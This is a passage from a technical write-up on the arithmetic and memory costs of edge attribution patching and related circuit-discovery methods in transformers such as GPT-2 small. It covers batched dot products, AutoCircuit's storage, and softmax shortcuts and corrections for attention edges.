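A program can calculate EAP's dot products for all the edges at a position at once. In GPT-2 small, 157 nodes can start an edge (all except the logits), and there are 445 inputs where an edge can end. At position t, let Δ_t be the matrix whose 157 rows are the output differences, and let G_t be the matrix whose 445 rows are the gradients. Each row has 768 entries. The matrix product

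S_t = Δ_t G_tᵀ

then contains the score of every edge at position t.

To get position-summed scores, one adds these matrices over t. This is the same as placing the Δ_t side by side in one wide matrix, doing the same with the G_t, and multiplying once:

S = Σ Δ_t G_tᵀ = [Δ_1 … Δ_T] [G_1 … G_T]ᵀ.

In the earlier two-token example, the wide rows are (2, −1, 1, 2) and (0.5, −1, −1, −0.25). Their dot product is 1 + 1 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is the position-summed score. The per-position scores come from the same four products, with the first two adding to 2 and the last two adding to −1.5.

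Keeping positions separate therefore takes no extra multiplications. It saves T − 1 additions per edge, but storing the output takes T times as much memory.

The full product has 157 × 445 = 69,865 entries per position, of which 32,491 are edges. The others pair a node with an input that does not come after it. A program can calculate these extra entries and discard them, which roughly doubles the arithmetic, or it can avoid them by multiplying each layer's gradients only by the output differences of earlier nodes.

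Scoring only the 32,491 real edges takes 32,491 × 768 ≈ 25 million multiplications per token. On a 14-token prompt, this comes to about 0.7 billion operations including additions, or 7% of the 10.4 billion for EAP's three passes. Exact patching takes about 124 million multiplications per token for each edge, whereas EAP takes 768.

These figures cover edges within a position. Attention edges need a separate calculation because patching a key, query or value changes a head's output differently for each pair of positions.

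### How the dot products compare with a forward pass

In larger models, the dot products take up a larger share of the compute. Let D be the width of the residual stream. Nearly all edges run from one head to the query, key or value input of a later head. With HL heads in the model, there are about H²L²/2 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and three edges for each pair. The scores therefore take about

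(3/2)H²L²D multiplications per token.

A layer with the proportions of GPT-2 has about 12D² weights, so a forward pass through L layers takes about 12LD² multiplications per token. Dividing the first number by the second gives

ratio ≈ H²L/(8D).

Prompt length cancels out of the ratio because both numbers are per token and the estimate leaves out the part of attention that grows with T². In most models, the heads in a layer split the residual stream's width equally, so each head has width d = D/H. The ratio then simplifies to HL/(8d), the number of heads in the model divided by eight times the width of a head.

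| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Width | Dot products, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 1.6 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 80 | 64 | 8,192 | 5.0 |

For GPT-2 small, the ratio falls to 0.20 if the forward pass includes the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. That matrix holds almost a third of the model's 124 million parameters, but its share is much smaller in large models.

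The dot products add little compute to EAP's three passes in GPT-2 small, but in Chinchilla 70B they take more compute than all three passes combined. With heads of width 128, a common width, models with more than roughly 3,000 heads spend more compute on the dot products than on the passes.

### The formula from Kramár and colleagues

Kramár and colleagues include this arithmetic in an appendix on edges. They give the number of multiplications as

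D T (1 − 1/L) |N|²/2,

where |N| is the number of nodes and the factor 1 − 1/L removes pairs in the same layer. Elsewhere in the paper, a node's copies at different positions count as separate nodes. In this formula, however, |N| must mean the number of nodes at one position. The dot products only join nodes at the same position, and the factor T already accounts for repeating them at every position. Including the copies in |N| would make the result T² times too large, or 196 times on a 14-token prompt.

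Kramár and colleagues report that on Pythia-2.8B the dot products take more compute than the activation differences and gradients, even with one node per MLP layer. They treat each head's query, key, value and output as four nodes, so the model has 32 × (4 × 32 + 1) = 4,128 nodes per position. Their formula then gives 21 billion multiplications per token, or about 8.4 forward passes, which agrees with the reported finding.

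But the formula includes pairs that are not edges, such as the query of one head with the query of a later head. The same appendix lists the real types of edge between two layers, which add up to 3H² + 4H + 1 edges at each position. For Pythia-2.8B, the total is 4.1 billion multiplications per token, or 1.6 forward passes, about half of what EAP's three passes take. On a model of this size, the dot products take more compute than the passes only if the program also calculates the pairs that are not edges. The claim does hold for models as large as Chinchilla 70B.

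The list of edge types also agrees with the count at the start of this section. It gives 66 × 481 = 31,746 edges for the 66 pairs of layers in GPT-2 small, but leaves out those from the embedding (445), from the heads and MLPs to the output (156), and from heads to the MLP in the same layer (144). Adding these gives 32,491.

### When better gradients multiply the arithmetic

Some improvements to EAP also increase the number of dot products, but averaging gradients along a path, as in EAP-IG, need not. The activation difference is the same at every step, so a program can average the gradients first and multiply once. Calculating scores at each of the m steps and then averaging them gives the same result but repeats the whole product m times.

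This shortcut doesn't work with GradDrop, which takes the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, so every gradient needs its own dot products. Kramár and colleagues calculate that this multiplies the arithmetic by L, or by (L + 1)/2 if the program reuses duplicate gradients. On Pythia-2.8B, the dot products would take as much compute as about 27 forward passes, up from 1.6. Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out of their recommended method for edges, partly because edge scores already help to reveal cancellation. If a node's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, the scores of its outgoing edges can show the two effects separately.

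They do recommend a correction for attention weights near zero or one, where gradients are unreliable. The correction recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for later steps. For an edge into a query at position t, this means taking the dot product of the changed query with the key at each position up to t. That requires t dot products instead of one, or (T + 1)/2 on average over a sequence of T positions. Edges into keys require about as many.

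For GPT-2 small on 14 tokens, the correction multiplies the arithmetic for edges into queries and keys by 7.5, and the total by about five. On long prompts, converting the difference into a query or key vector first takes less compute, because these vectors have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. At 1,024 tokens, this lowers the factor for those edges from 513 to about 107. The compute for scores within a position is proportional to prompt length without the correction, but the correction adds a part that grows with the square of prompt length.

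### Single neurons as nodes

The counts so far treat each MLP layer as one node. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP, or 36,864 in total. If each neuron is a node, the graph has about 633 million edges at every position, 19,500 times as many as before. A 14-token prompt would have 8.9 billion, not counting attention edges. Scoring each with a 768-entry dot product would take as much compute as about 5,700 forward passes.

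Kramár and colleagues describe a way to avoid most of this work. A neuron always writes to the residual stream in the same direction, given by a vector of output weights w_u, and only the size of its activation changes. Similarly, a later neuron v reads the stream through a fixed vector of input weights r_v. If the normalisation scale stays at its clean value, the score of the edge at position t is

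Δa_u,t · (r_vᵀ w_u) · g_v,t,

where Δa_u,t is the change in u's activation and g_v,t is the gradient at v's input, including the normalisation scale. The middle factor is the only dot product, and it is the same at every position and on every prompt. A program can calculate it once for each pair of neurons and reuse it. Edges between neurons and attention heads become cheaper in a similar way, needing dot products only as long as a head's width. By the count of Kramár and colleagues, scoring all the edges in GPT-2 small then takes about 15 forward passes.

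With this shortcut, scoring each position separately takes extra multiplications. The program must multiply by the fixed factor at every position, whereas for a position-summed score it can add up Δa_u,t · g_v,t over all positions and multiply by that factor once at the end. The extra multiplications nearly double the work for edges between neurons.

The fixed factors also take up space. GPT-2 small has 11 times as many of them as MLP weights, and the ratio grows with the number of layers. In Chinchilla 70B, pairs of neurons in different layers would form 3.4 trillion edges at each position. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest looking only for the largest scores, or for those above a threshold, instead of calculating and storing them all.

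Scoring neurons only as nodes takes only one multiplication per neuron and position. A researcher can use these scores to choose 1,000 neurons at a position and then score only the edges between them, at most 499,500. However, this can miss a neuron with large outgoing edges of opposite sign, because they cancel in its node score.

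## Memory for activations, gradients and scores at each position

EAP's three passes produce large arrays that the program must hold until it has computed the scores. Most of this memory is the same whether or not EAP keeps a separate score for each position, because the activations and gradients have one vector per token either way. In GPT-2 small, the scores take up less memory than the activations or the gradients.

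### What has to be in memory

Let B be the number of prompt pairs in a batch and b the number of bytes per number, which is 4 for 32-bit numbers. Let n_s be the number of sources, the nodes whose outputs start edges, and n_t the number of targets, the inputs where edges end. GPT-2 small has 157 sources and 445 targets, each with a vector of width D = 768. As before, P is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H the number of heads per layer, T the number of tokens and E the number of edges at each position.

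| Stored in memory | Bytes | Per token and example | 16 prompts of 14 tokens | 16 prompts of 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Pb | – | 0.5 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Activations saved for the backward pass | BTL(9D + HT)b | 0.34–0.92 MB | 76 MB | 15.1 GB |
| Differences at the sources | BTn_sDb | 0.48 MB | 108 MB | 7.9 GB |
| Gradients at the targets | BTn_tDb | 1.37 MB | 306 MB | 22.4 GB |
| Per-position scores, averaged over examples | TEb | 0.13 MB per token | 1.8 MB | 133 MB |

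The saved activations are the values the backward pass needs to differentiate each operation. In a GPT-2 layer these are the inputs of the two normalisation steps (2D numbers per token), the queries, keys and values (3D), the attention weights (HT) and the input of the MLP's activation function (4D). Most programs save somewhat more than this minimum. If weight gradients are on, PyTorch also stores the input of every weight matrix (another 7D per layer) and a gradient for every weight (another 0.5 GB). The corrupted run needs no backward pass, so it can run with gradients off and save nothing.

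Peak memory is lower than the sum of the rows because PyTorch frees the saved activations layer by layer during the backward pass, as the target gradients accumulate.

Scores summed over positions would take 0.13 MB in total. Keeping positions separate multiplies that by T, but even for a single 1,024-token prompt, the scores take about a quarter as much memory as the difference array. PEAP's attention edges add 0.2 MB of scores at 14 tokens and 0.9 GB at 1,024.

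### A separate input for every query, key and value

Almost all of the gradient memory comes from the attention heads. Programs usually give each head input its own copy of the residual stream, as Nanda suggested picturing. This makes 36 copies in each layer, for the query, key and value inputs of the 12 heads. The copies have the same values on the clean run, but each gets its own gradient.

In GPT-2 small, 432 of the 445 targets are inputs of this kind, and their gradients take 1.33 MB per token. The copies can also increase the memory needed for saved activations. If the normalisation step runs on each copy, backpropagation has to keep 36 inputs per layer for that step instead of one, which adds 1.29 MB per token, or another 21 GB for the 16 prompts of 1,024 tokens.

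TransformerLens, an open-source library for reading and changing activations inside language models, leaves these copies off by default to save memory. Users turn them on with the use_split_qkv_input option. The AutoCircuit library has a related setting, separate_qkv. With one input per head instead of three, GPT-2 small has only 157 targets, and their gradients take 0.48 MB per token. But the scores no longer distinguish edges that influence where a head attends from edges that influence what it copies.

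### What AutoCircuit stores

AutoCircuit contains two implementations of EAP that return the same scores. The slower one, documented in AutoCircuit's *Edge attribution patching*, replicates the original code by Syed and colleagues and serves only to check the faster one. It stores the gradients at all targets and a full cache of activations for each of the two prompts. For each edge in turn, it multiplies the gradient by the difference in activations and keeps the position axis until a single call sums over examples, positions and width.

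This version uses more memory than EAP requires. It turns on gradients for all the parameters, and its two caches hold every activation in the model, including the 432 head inputs. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes names_filter, which restricts a cache to chosen activations. Keeping only the 157 sources would reduce each cache to 0.48 MB per token.

*How to do patching fast* explains the faster version, which gives every edge a number called a mask. For an edge from u to v with mask α, the input of v shifts by α(z*_u − z_u). At α = 0 the model runs unchanged, and the derivative of the metric with respect to α is exactly the EAP score. PyTorch therefore computes the scores as ordinary parameter gradients, so the program doesn't need to collect the gradients at the targets.

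In AutoCircuit's *Graph utils*, each target has one mask entry for every earlier source. The masks have a position axis only if the user sets the prompt length with the argument `seq_len`. The GPT-2 example in AutoCircuit's *Circuit Discovery* omits this argument, so its scores are summed over positions. Setting `seq_len` gives each within-position edge a separate score at each position, without extra passes. The masks and their gradients then take 0.26 MB per token.

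Setting seq_len also increases CPU memory use, because AutoCircuit then creates a Python object for every edge at every position, or 33 million objects at 1,024 tokens. At a low estimate of 100 bytes each, they take 3.3 GB, compared with 133 MB for the scores.

The activations take much more GPU memory than the masks. According to AutoCircuit's *Ablation activations*, the library stores the corrupted outputs in an array with axes for source, example, position and width. As described in AutoCircuit's *Patch wrapper*, all nodes share a second array of the same shape, which holds the outputs of the current run. Together, the arrays take 0.96 MB for each token in each example.

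To differentiate with respect to a mask, PyTorch must also save the difference that the mask multiplied. If the queries, keys, values and MLP in each layer compute separate difference arrays, the saved arrays contain 3,781 vectors per token instead of 157. They take up 11.6 MB per token for each example, over eight times what the target gradients would have taken. This amount grows with the square of the number of layers, so masks suit small models better than large ones.

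AutoCircuit also collects the corrupted activations of the whole dataset before it starts scoring. The GPT-2 example has 128 training prompts in batches of 16. If each prompt has 15 tokens, including a start-of-text token, one batch takes 116 MB and all eight take 926 MB. AutoCircuit's *Mask gradient* code then clones the current batch's array, which adds another 116 MB.

Plain EAP doesn't need to keep the activations for all eight batches, because it uses each batch only once. Integrated gradients reuses them, because its outer loop runs over the interpolation steps and returns to every batch at each step. If the outer loop ran over batches instead, it would take the same number of passes and need only one batch's activations in memory at a time.

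Another library, CircuitKIT, includes PEAP among its thirteen discovery methods. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe PEAP as a research-tier method that they validated only on IOI in GPT-2. All thirteen methods save their results in a shared format with one score per node or neuron. The paper describes no position axis in this format, so users who need per-position scores may want to check whether the saved file still contains them.

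### Scoring during the backward pass

The most effective way to save memory is to discard each gradient as soon as it has been used, which takes no extra arithmetic. PyTorch can call a function, known as a backward hook, as soon as it has computed the gradient at a chosen point. The function multiplies this gradient by the stored differences of all earlier nodes and adds the products to the score array. The program then holds only one layer's head gradients at any time, 36 vectors instead of 445, which reduces gradient memory from 1.37 MB to 0.11 MB per token.

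Each hook uses only earlier outputs, so it also skips pairs that are not edges. The corrupted run has to come first so that all the differences are ready when the backward pass starts.

The program needs only one array for the differences. It writes the corrupted outputs into the array, then subtracts each clean output as the clean run produces it. This takes half as much memory as storing both sets of outputs. The program can also leave out positions where the two prompts have identical activations, such as the first nine positions of the IOI pair.

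An EAP-IG program cannot both score in the hook and average the gradients before multiplying, because averaging requires storing the gradients at all the targets. If it scores in the hook, it must repeat the dot products at every step. In GPT-2 small, with the five steps that Hanna and colleagues chose, the four repetitions add about 7% to the compute of the 11 passes, which is worth it to save 1.26 MB per token. In a model like Chinchilla 70B, where one round of dot products takes as much compute as five forward passes, the repetitions would add the compute of 20 forward passes.

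GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its logits take 0.2 MB at each position of each example. The IOI metric uses only the logits at the last position, but AutoCircuit computes them at every position and then selects the last. Computing only the last position's logits would save more memory and remove almost a third of the arithmetic in a forward pass.

### Storing heads at their own width

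A head in GPT-2 small computes a vector z of width 64, which the output matrix W_O expands to 768 before the head adds it to the residual stream. Storing z instead of the expanded vector takes a twelfth of the space. For node scores this changes nothing, because

(W_O Δz)ᵀ ∇_o M = Δzᵀ (W_Oᵀ ∇_o M) = Δzᵀ ∇_z M,

where Δz is the change in z and ∇_o M is the gradient with respect to the expanded output. The program can take both the difference and the gradient at width 64 and get the same score.

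Edge scores are computed from the expanded vector because the gradient at the target has the width of the residual stream. The program can store Δz and multiply it by W_O when computing a score. The 144 heads then take 0.037 MB per token instead of 0.44 MB. With the embedding and the 12 MLPs at full width, the difference array shrinks from 0.48 MB to 0.077 MB per token. Expanding every head once takes 6% of the multiplications in a forward pass. But a program that scores in backward hooks and discards the expanded vectors each time must repeat the expansion for every later layer, which brings the total to 74% of a forward pass.

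The same approach works on the target side and makes the 36 copies of the residual stream unnecessary. The backward pass already produces a gradient of width 64 for each head's query, key and value. Multiplying this gradient by the head's transposed weight matrix, and then by the derivative of the normalisation step, gives the gradient at the head's private input. The matrix products for all 432 inputs take 17% of a forward pass, but the model can then run in its ordinary form, without saving an extra 1.29 MB of activations per token.

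### Trading time for memory

With **gradient checkpointing**, the program saves only the input of each layer and recomputes the other activations during the backward pass. This takes one more forward pass, which raises EAP's compute by a third. For the 16 prompts of 1,024 tokens, with the copied head inputs, it reduces the saved activations from 36 GB to 3.6 GB. The recomputation also runs the forward hooks a second time. A hook that subtracts the clean output from the difference array would subtract it twice, so the program has to disable that hook after the first run.

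**Groups of layers.** Another option is to hold the differences for one group of source layers at a time and repeat the passes for each group. Using four groups of three layers reduces the difference array to about a quarter of its size, but takes up to 12 passes instead of three. Some of these passes can stop early, the corrupted run at the last layer of the group and the backward pass at the first target that reads from the group. Storing the heads at their own width saves more memory than grouping and takes less time.

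**Groups of positions.** Splitting the prompt into groups of positions limits the memory for temporary results in the scoring step and adds almost no time. It doesn't reduce the memory for the passes, because the model must still process all the tokens together.

**Smaller batches.** Every row of the table except the weights and the averaged scores is proportional to B, so a batch size of one makes those rows 16 times smaller in the examples above. The total arithmetic stays the same, but each pass has to read all 0.5 GB of weights however few prompts it processes, so short prompts run much less efficiently. The batch size also changes the scale of the scores in AutoCircuit, which averages the metric within each batch and adds up the gradients over batches. Going from 16 prompts per batch to one therefore multiplies every score by 16. The ranking stays the same, but a fixed threshold would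 select different edges.

**Lower precision.** Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the memory and usually shortens the running time, but it can make the differences between clean and corrupted activations inaccurate. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. A clean activation of 1 and a corrupted one of 1.003 both become 1, so their difference disappears. If the corrupted value is 1.010, the difference comes out as 0.0078, which is 22% too small. It is safer to run the model and subtract in 32 bits, and to round only the result to 16. This halves the memory for the differences, with a rounding error of at most 0.4% in each entry, but the saved activations still take up 32 bits each.

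**CPU memory.** A program can move the differences to the computer's main memory and bring them back one layer at a time. Over a link that carries 25 GB per second, the 7.9 GB in the long-prompt example take about 0.3 seconds each way. A GPU that performs 50 trillion operations per second takes about as long to run the three passes. Moving arrays while the GPU works on other layers can reduce this delay. AutoCircuit's stored activations for later batches would be easy to move, since the program doesn't need them until it reaches those batches.

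### Signed and absolute sums

Computing signed scores summed over positions doesn't require a separate score for each position. The matrix product in the backward hook can sum over examples, positions and width at once, and the program adds the result to an array of 32,491 running totals.

Some researchers sum absolute values instead, so that scores with opposite signs don't cancel. In the two-token example with scores of 2 and −1.5, the signed sum is 0.5 and the absolute sum is 3.5. The program can't take an absolute value until it has finished the dot product for that position, so it must briefly store each position's score, but the number of multiplications stays the same.

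In GPT-2 small, the last layer's heads have the most incoming edges, with 36 × 144 = 5,184 at each position. Their scores take 21 KB for each token in each prompt, or 340 MB for 16 prompts of 1,024 tokens. Processing 64 positions at a time reduces this to 21 MB, because the program can discard each group of scores after adding their absolute values to the total.

Memory use also depends on whether the program takes absolute values before or after averaging over the dataset. If it takes them after, it must keep all T × E running averages until the end. Taking them separately for each prompt requires only temporary scores, but those need an example axis, which AutoCircuit's masks normally lack. AutoCircuit has an experimental option to repeat the masks for each prompt in the batch, but its documentation warns that this breaks other parts of the library. With positions kept separate, the masks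 and gradients for 16 prompts of 14 tokens would take 58 MB.

### Measured figures

Recent comparisons of these methods report running time but not peak memory. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* reports that, on one H100 GPU, EAP took 4 seconds on GPT-2 small and edge pruning, which finds circuits by training a mask, took 2,921 seconds. The paper mentions that edge pruning needs additional memory but doesn't give the amount.

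Seth and colleagues compared their six main methods only on GPT-2 small, the one model size at which all six fit comfortably in memory. IBCircuit, another method that trains a mask, caused this limit because it processes all its examples in a single batch. The paper doesn't give the limit in gigabytes.

Their timings suggest that a larger score array barely slows EAP. On Llama-3.2-1B, EAP took 82 seconds to score 528 nodes and 77 seconds to score 1,179,648 neurons. The larger set of scores takes only 4.7 MB in 32-bit numbers.

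Researchers can measure peak memory on their own hardware with PyTorch's `max_memory_allocated`. To find the memory for each additional prompt, they can measure the peak at two batch sizes and divide the difference in bytes by the difference in the number of prompts. For GPT-2 small at 14 tokens, the table's estimate is at most 31 MB per prompt, excluding the copied head inputs, which can add another 18 MB. A much higher measurement suggests that the program is keeping full caches or saving the same differences several times.

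## Attention edges that connect different positions

The EAP formula requires u's output to be one term in the sum that v reads, which is true only within one position's residual stream. Between positions, an attention head multiplies the value vector from another position by a weight that depends on the query and all the keys. PEAP therefore keeps the EAP formula for edges within a position and adds three scoring rules for connections inside a head.

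### Three links for each pair of positions

A head computes its attention weights at position t from the query–key products s_ti = q_tᵀk_i/√d, where d is the width of the head. A softmax turns these products into weights that add up to one:

a_ti = exp(s_ti) / Σ exp(s_tj), summed over j ≤ t.

PEAP's three attention edges for each pair of positions t′ ≤ t are a value link, a key link and a query link. To score a link, Haklay and colleagues change one ingredient of the head's output at t to its corrupted version and recalculate that output as o*_t. The score is

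(o*_t − o_t)ᵀ g_t,

where g_t is the gradient of the metric with respect to the head's output at t. Each link changes a different ingredient:

- **Value link.** The corrupted value v*_t′ replaces v_t′, and the attention weights stay the same. The output changes by a_tt′ W_O(v*_t′ − v_t′).
- **Key link.** The corrupted key k*_t′ replaces k_t′. This changes only the product s_tt′, but the softmax then changes all the weights at position t.
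- **Query link.** The corrupted query q*_t replaces q_t, but only in its product with k_t′. The products with all other keys keep the clean query.

All three rules calculate the head's new output exactly and use a linear approximation only for that output's effect on the metric.

The value rule divides the ordinary attribution patching score of v_t′ among the positions t that can attend to t′. The gradient at v_t′ is the sum of a_tt′ W_Oᵀ g_t over these positions, so the scores of the value links leaving t′ add up to the attribution patching score of v_t′.

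The query link is less intuitive because a query belongs to position t and carries no information from t′. Its score estimates the effect that changing the query has through the head's attention to t′. Kramár and colleagues instead describe a single edge from each query to the head's output at the same position, which gives T query edges per head, compared with T(T + 1)/2 in PEAP.

### One head with three tokens

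This example uses invented numbers for one attention head on a three-token prompt. To keep the arithmetic short, every vector has one entry and W_O = 1. At position 3 the clean query is 1, the corrupted query is 2, and the gradient g_3 is 2.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean key | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Exponential of the clean query–key product | 4 | 2 | 2 |
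| Clean attention weight | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Clean value | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Corrupted key | 2.485 | 2.639 | −1.386 |
| Corrupted value | 6 | 3 | −1 |

The clean output at position 3 is 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 2.5. The calculations for the three links from position 1 to position 3 follow.

For the value link, the value at position 1 rises from 4 to 6 and its weight stays at 0.5. This raises the output by 1 to 3.5, and the score is 1 × 2 = 2.

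For the key link, the exponential at position 1 rises from 4 to 12, while the other two stay at 2. The weights become 12/16, 2/16 and 2/16, or 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. The output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.125 × 2 = 3.25, and the score is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5.

For the query link, the product at position 1 doubles to 2.773, and its exponential is 16. The weights become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The output is then 3.4, and the score is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

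The same steps for the other two positions give nine scores in total:

| Link to position 3 | From position 1 | From position 2 | From position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Key | 1.5 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| Query | 1.8 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

The key link from position 3 has a positive score even though the corrupted key reduces attention to that position from 0.25 to 0.04. The value there is 0, below the head's output of 2.5, so moving attention elsewhere raises the output.

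The three query scores sum to 0.6, but replacing the query in all three products at once gives exponentials of 16, 4 and 4, an output of 3.0 and a score of 1.0. The separate scores don't sum to the joint score because the products share one softmax. The same is true of key links that arrive at the same position. To first order, the effects of key links from one position to several later ones do sum to their joint effect, because each link changes a different output.

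### From T³ to T² operations

A program that follows the key and query rules literally recalculates a whole softmax for every link. A head has T(T + 1)/2 pairs of positions, and the softmax at position t has t entries, so the program must calculate T(T + 1)(2T + 1)/6 entries for the keys alone. On a 1,000-token prompt, this is 334 million entries per head, or 48 billion for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

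Kramár and colleagues describe the same problem for their own method. They use the fact that changing one key alters only one query–key product for each query to reduce the computation from order T³ to order T².

Let p be the clean attention weight on position j, and p′ the weight after its product changes. The exponentials at the other positions stay the same, so the other weights keep their proportions and shrink or grow together. Let w_j = W_O v_j be what position j contributes at full weight, and let m be the weighted average of the same quantity over all other positions. Then the old and new outputs are

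o = p w_j + (1 − p) m,

o* = p′ w_j + (1 − p′) m.

Subtracting the first from the second gives o* − o = (p′ − p)(w_j − m). The first equation also gives w_j − o = (1 − p)(w_j − m). Combining the two eliminates m:

o* − o = (p′ − p)/(1 − p) × (w_j − o).

The new weight doesn't require a new softmax either. The odds p/(1 − p) equal the exponential at j divided by the sum of the others. If the product changes by Δs, the odds are multiplied by exp(Δs), so

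p′ = σ(log(p/(1 − p)) + Δs),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function.

In the example, the key link from position 3 has p = 0.25, or odds of 1/3. The corrupted key divides the exponential by 8, so the new odds are 1/24 and p′ = 0.04. The output changes by (0.04 − 0.25)/0.75 × (0 − 2.5) = 0.7, and the score is 1.4, as in the table.

Each of PEAP's query links also changes only one product, so the same formula applies. Taking the dot products with the gradient first simplifies the calculation further. A program can then use just w_jᵀg_t for each pair of positions and oᵀg_t for each position, without building the new output vectors.

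The remaining work for each pair is mostly four dot products of width d. Two multiply the clean query by the corrupted key and the corrupted query by the clean key. The other two multiply the clean and corrupted values by a gradient of width d, which the backward pass already provides. In GPT-2 small, where d is 64, this takes 256 multiplications for three links, or about 85 per link, compared with 768 for an edge within a position. All attention edges together take 0.2% of the compute of a forward pass at 14 tokens and about 15% at 1,024, if the program skips pairs in which the key comes after the query.

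### Attention weights close to one

The formula becomes unstable when p is close to 1, because it multiplies by w_j − o and divides by 1 − p, which are both close to zero. These small factors cancel in exact arithmetic, but on a computer each has a rounding error.

In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If an attention weight p is so close to 1 that 1 − p is 10⁻⁶, rounding p can change 1 − p by 3%. If one product exceeds the log of the summed exponentials at all other positions by 18, p rounds to exactly 1 and the program divides by zero. In bfloat16, any weight above about 0.998 rounds to 1. Haklay and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B in bfloat16, so anyone who combines the shortcut with their setup should calculate the attention weights at higher precision.

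Kramár and colleagues' pseudocode for the shortcut works with logarithms. For the position with the largest weight, it calculates the log odds from the query–key products without first computing 1 − p. It also uses different expressions for (p′ − p)/(1 − p) depending on whether the weight rises or falls, which avoids numerical overflow.

The last step still multiplies this factor by the difference between w_jᵀg_t and oᵀg_t, which are nearly equal when p is close to 1, so subtracting them loses precision. When p is above 0.5, a program can avoid this subtraction by using the earlier form, (p′ − p)(w_j − m), and calculating the average m over the other positions directly. At most one position per query can have a weight above 0.5, so this adds at most one average per query and the total computation stays at order T². For all other positions, 1 − p is at least 0.5, so dividing by it is numerically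 safe.

### Saturated attention and the AtP\* correction

Kramár and colleagues originally developed the shortcut to correct the attribution patching scores of individual queries and keys. AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching, includes both this correction and GradDrop.

Plain attribution patching can miss queries and keys because of the shape of the softmax. When only one query-key product changes, its attention weight p follows a sigmoid curve with slope p(1 − p). This slope is almost zero when p is near 0 or 1, a condition known as *saturation*. Suppose a head gives a position a weight of 0.9999 on the clean prompt, and the corrupted key lowers the product by 12. The weight falls to 0.058, a drop of about 0.94. The linear estimate of the drop is 0.9999 × 0.0001 × 12 = 0.0012, which is nearly 800 times too small.

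The linear estimate can also be too large. For the key at position 3 in the three-token example, it gives a score of 2.6 instead of 1.4, because the slope becomes shallower as the weight falls from 0.25 towards zero.

The correction recalculates the attention weights exactly and multiplies their changes by the gradient of the metric with respect to the weights. For a query, the program combines the query from the corrupted run with all the keys from the clean run and computes one new softmax. For a key, it has to handle a different change in weights for each later query that can attend to that key. The shortcut saves a factor of T in this step.

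The scores of all PEAP key links that leave a position add up to exactly the corrected score of the key at that position. This doesn't hold for queries, because the AtP\* correction changes all the products of a query at once. In the three-token example, the query's corrected score is 1.0, but its three PEAP links add up to 0.6.

Kramár and colleagues tested the correction on single prompt pairs in Pythia-12B. On a pair about which country a city is in, plain attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys with large true effects. Patching many of these changed the attention weights a lot, as expected from saturation. The correction raised their ranks and accounted for most of the improvement in AtP\*, while GradDrop added less. They recommend the correction for attention nodes, both on single prompt pairs and on whole datasets.

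For nodes, the correction adds little compute. Kramár and colleagues put it at less than two forward passes for all queries and keys together, and it takes far less on short prompts. The method's two forward passes already compute the queries and keys, so the correction mainly repeats the part of attention that compares them. In GPT-2 small, repeating that part twice would take less than half a forward pass even at 1,024 tokens.

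*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) takes another approach, changing only the gradient in EAP. It recalculates the softmax in the backward pass at a temperature of 2, which means halving the query–key products first. This makes the attention weights more even and the gradients larger. With two positions and a clean weight of 0.9999, the weight used for the gradient drops to 0.990, and p(1 − p) rises about 98-fold. In the example above, the estimated fall would grow from 0.0012 to about 0.12, which is still eight times too small but large enough to distinguish the key from unimportant ones. The method needs no more dot products than EAP, whereas the exact correction multiplies their number when applied to edges.

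### The price for edges into queries and keys

For edges, the AtP\* correction replaces one dot product with an average of (T + 1)/2, and the program can calculate these in two ways. The first is to work at the width D of the residual stream, which needs D(T + 1)/2 multiplications per edge and position. The second is to convert the change in u's output to the head's width d before comparing it with the keys or queries, which needs Dd + d(T + 1)/2 multiplications. Dividing both by the D multiplications of a plain EAP edge, and choosing the smaller result, gives the factor that Kramár and colleagues report:

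min((T + 1)/2, d(1 + (T + 1)/(2D))).

| | Factor at 16 tokens | Factor at 1,000 tokens | Length at which the second way becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (d = 64, D = 768) | 8.5 | 106 | About 140 tokens |
| Llama-3-8B (d = 128, D = 4,096) | 8.5 | 144 | About 264 tokens |

At 1,000 tokens, the first way would multiply the work by 500.5 in both models.

About 64% of the edges within a position in GPT-2 small end at a query or a key. Without the correction, the dot products for all edges take about a fifth as much compute as a forward pass. With the correction, they take as much as about 1.2 forward passes at 16 tokens and 14 at 1,000 tokens, counting only the multiplications by weights in a forward pass. The correction therefore adds less compute than one more backward pass on short prompts, but on long prompts it takes several times as much as the three passes of EAP.

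A program can reduce the factor for edges that start at a head, which are the great majority. The head's output has only d entries before W_O expands it. For each pair of heads, the program can multiply W_O by the later head's query or key matrix in advance and reuse the resulting d × d matrix at every position. If the normalisation scale stays at its clean value, converting the change then takes d² multiplications instead of Dd. In GPT-2 small, this lowers the factor at 1,000 tokens from 106 to 47, and the matrices take up 311 MB in 32-bit numbers.

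PEAP doesn't apply this correction to edges within a position. It recalculates the softmax for its attention edges but scores an edge from an MLP into a key with the plain EAP formula. If the head's attention is saturated, the attention edge from a position through its key can have a large score while every edge into that key scores near zero. This matters because the last step of the method has to connect the attention edge to the edges into the key.

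### Building a connected circuit

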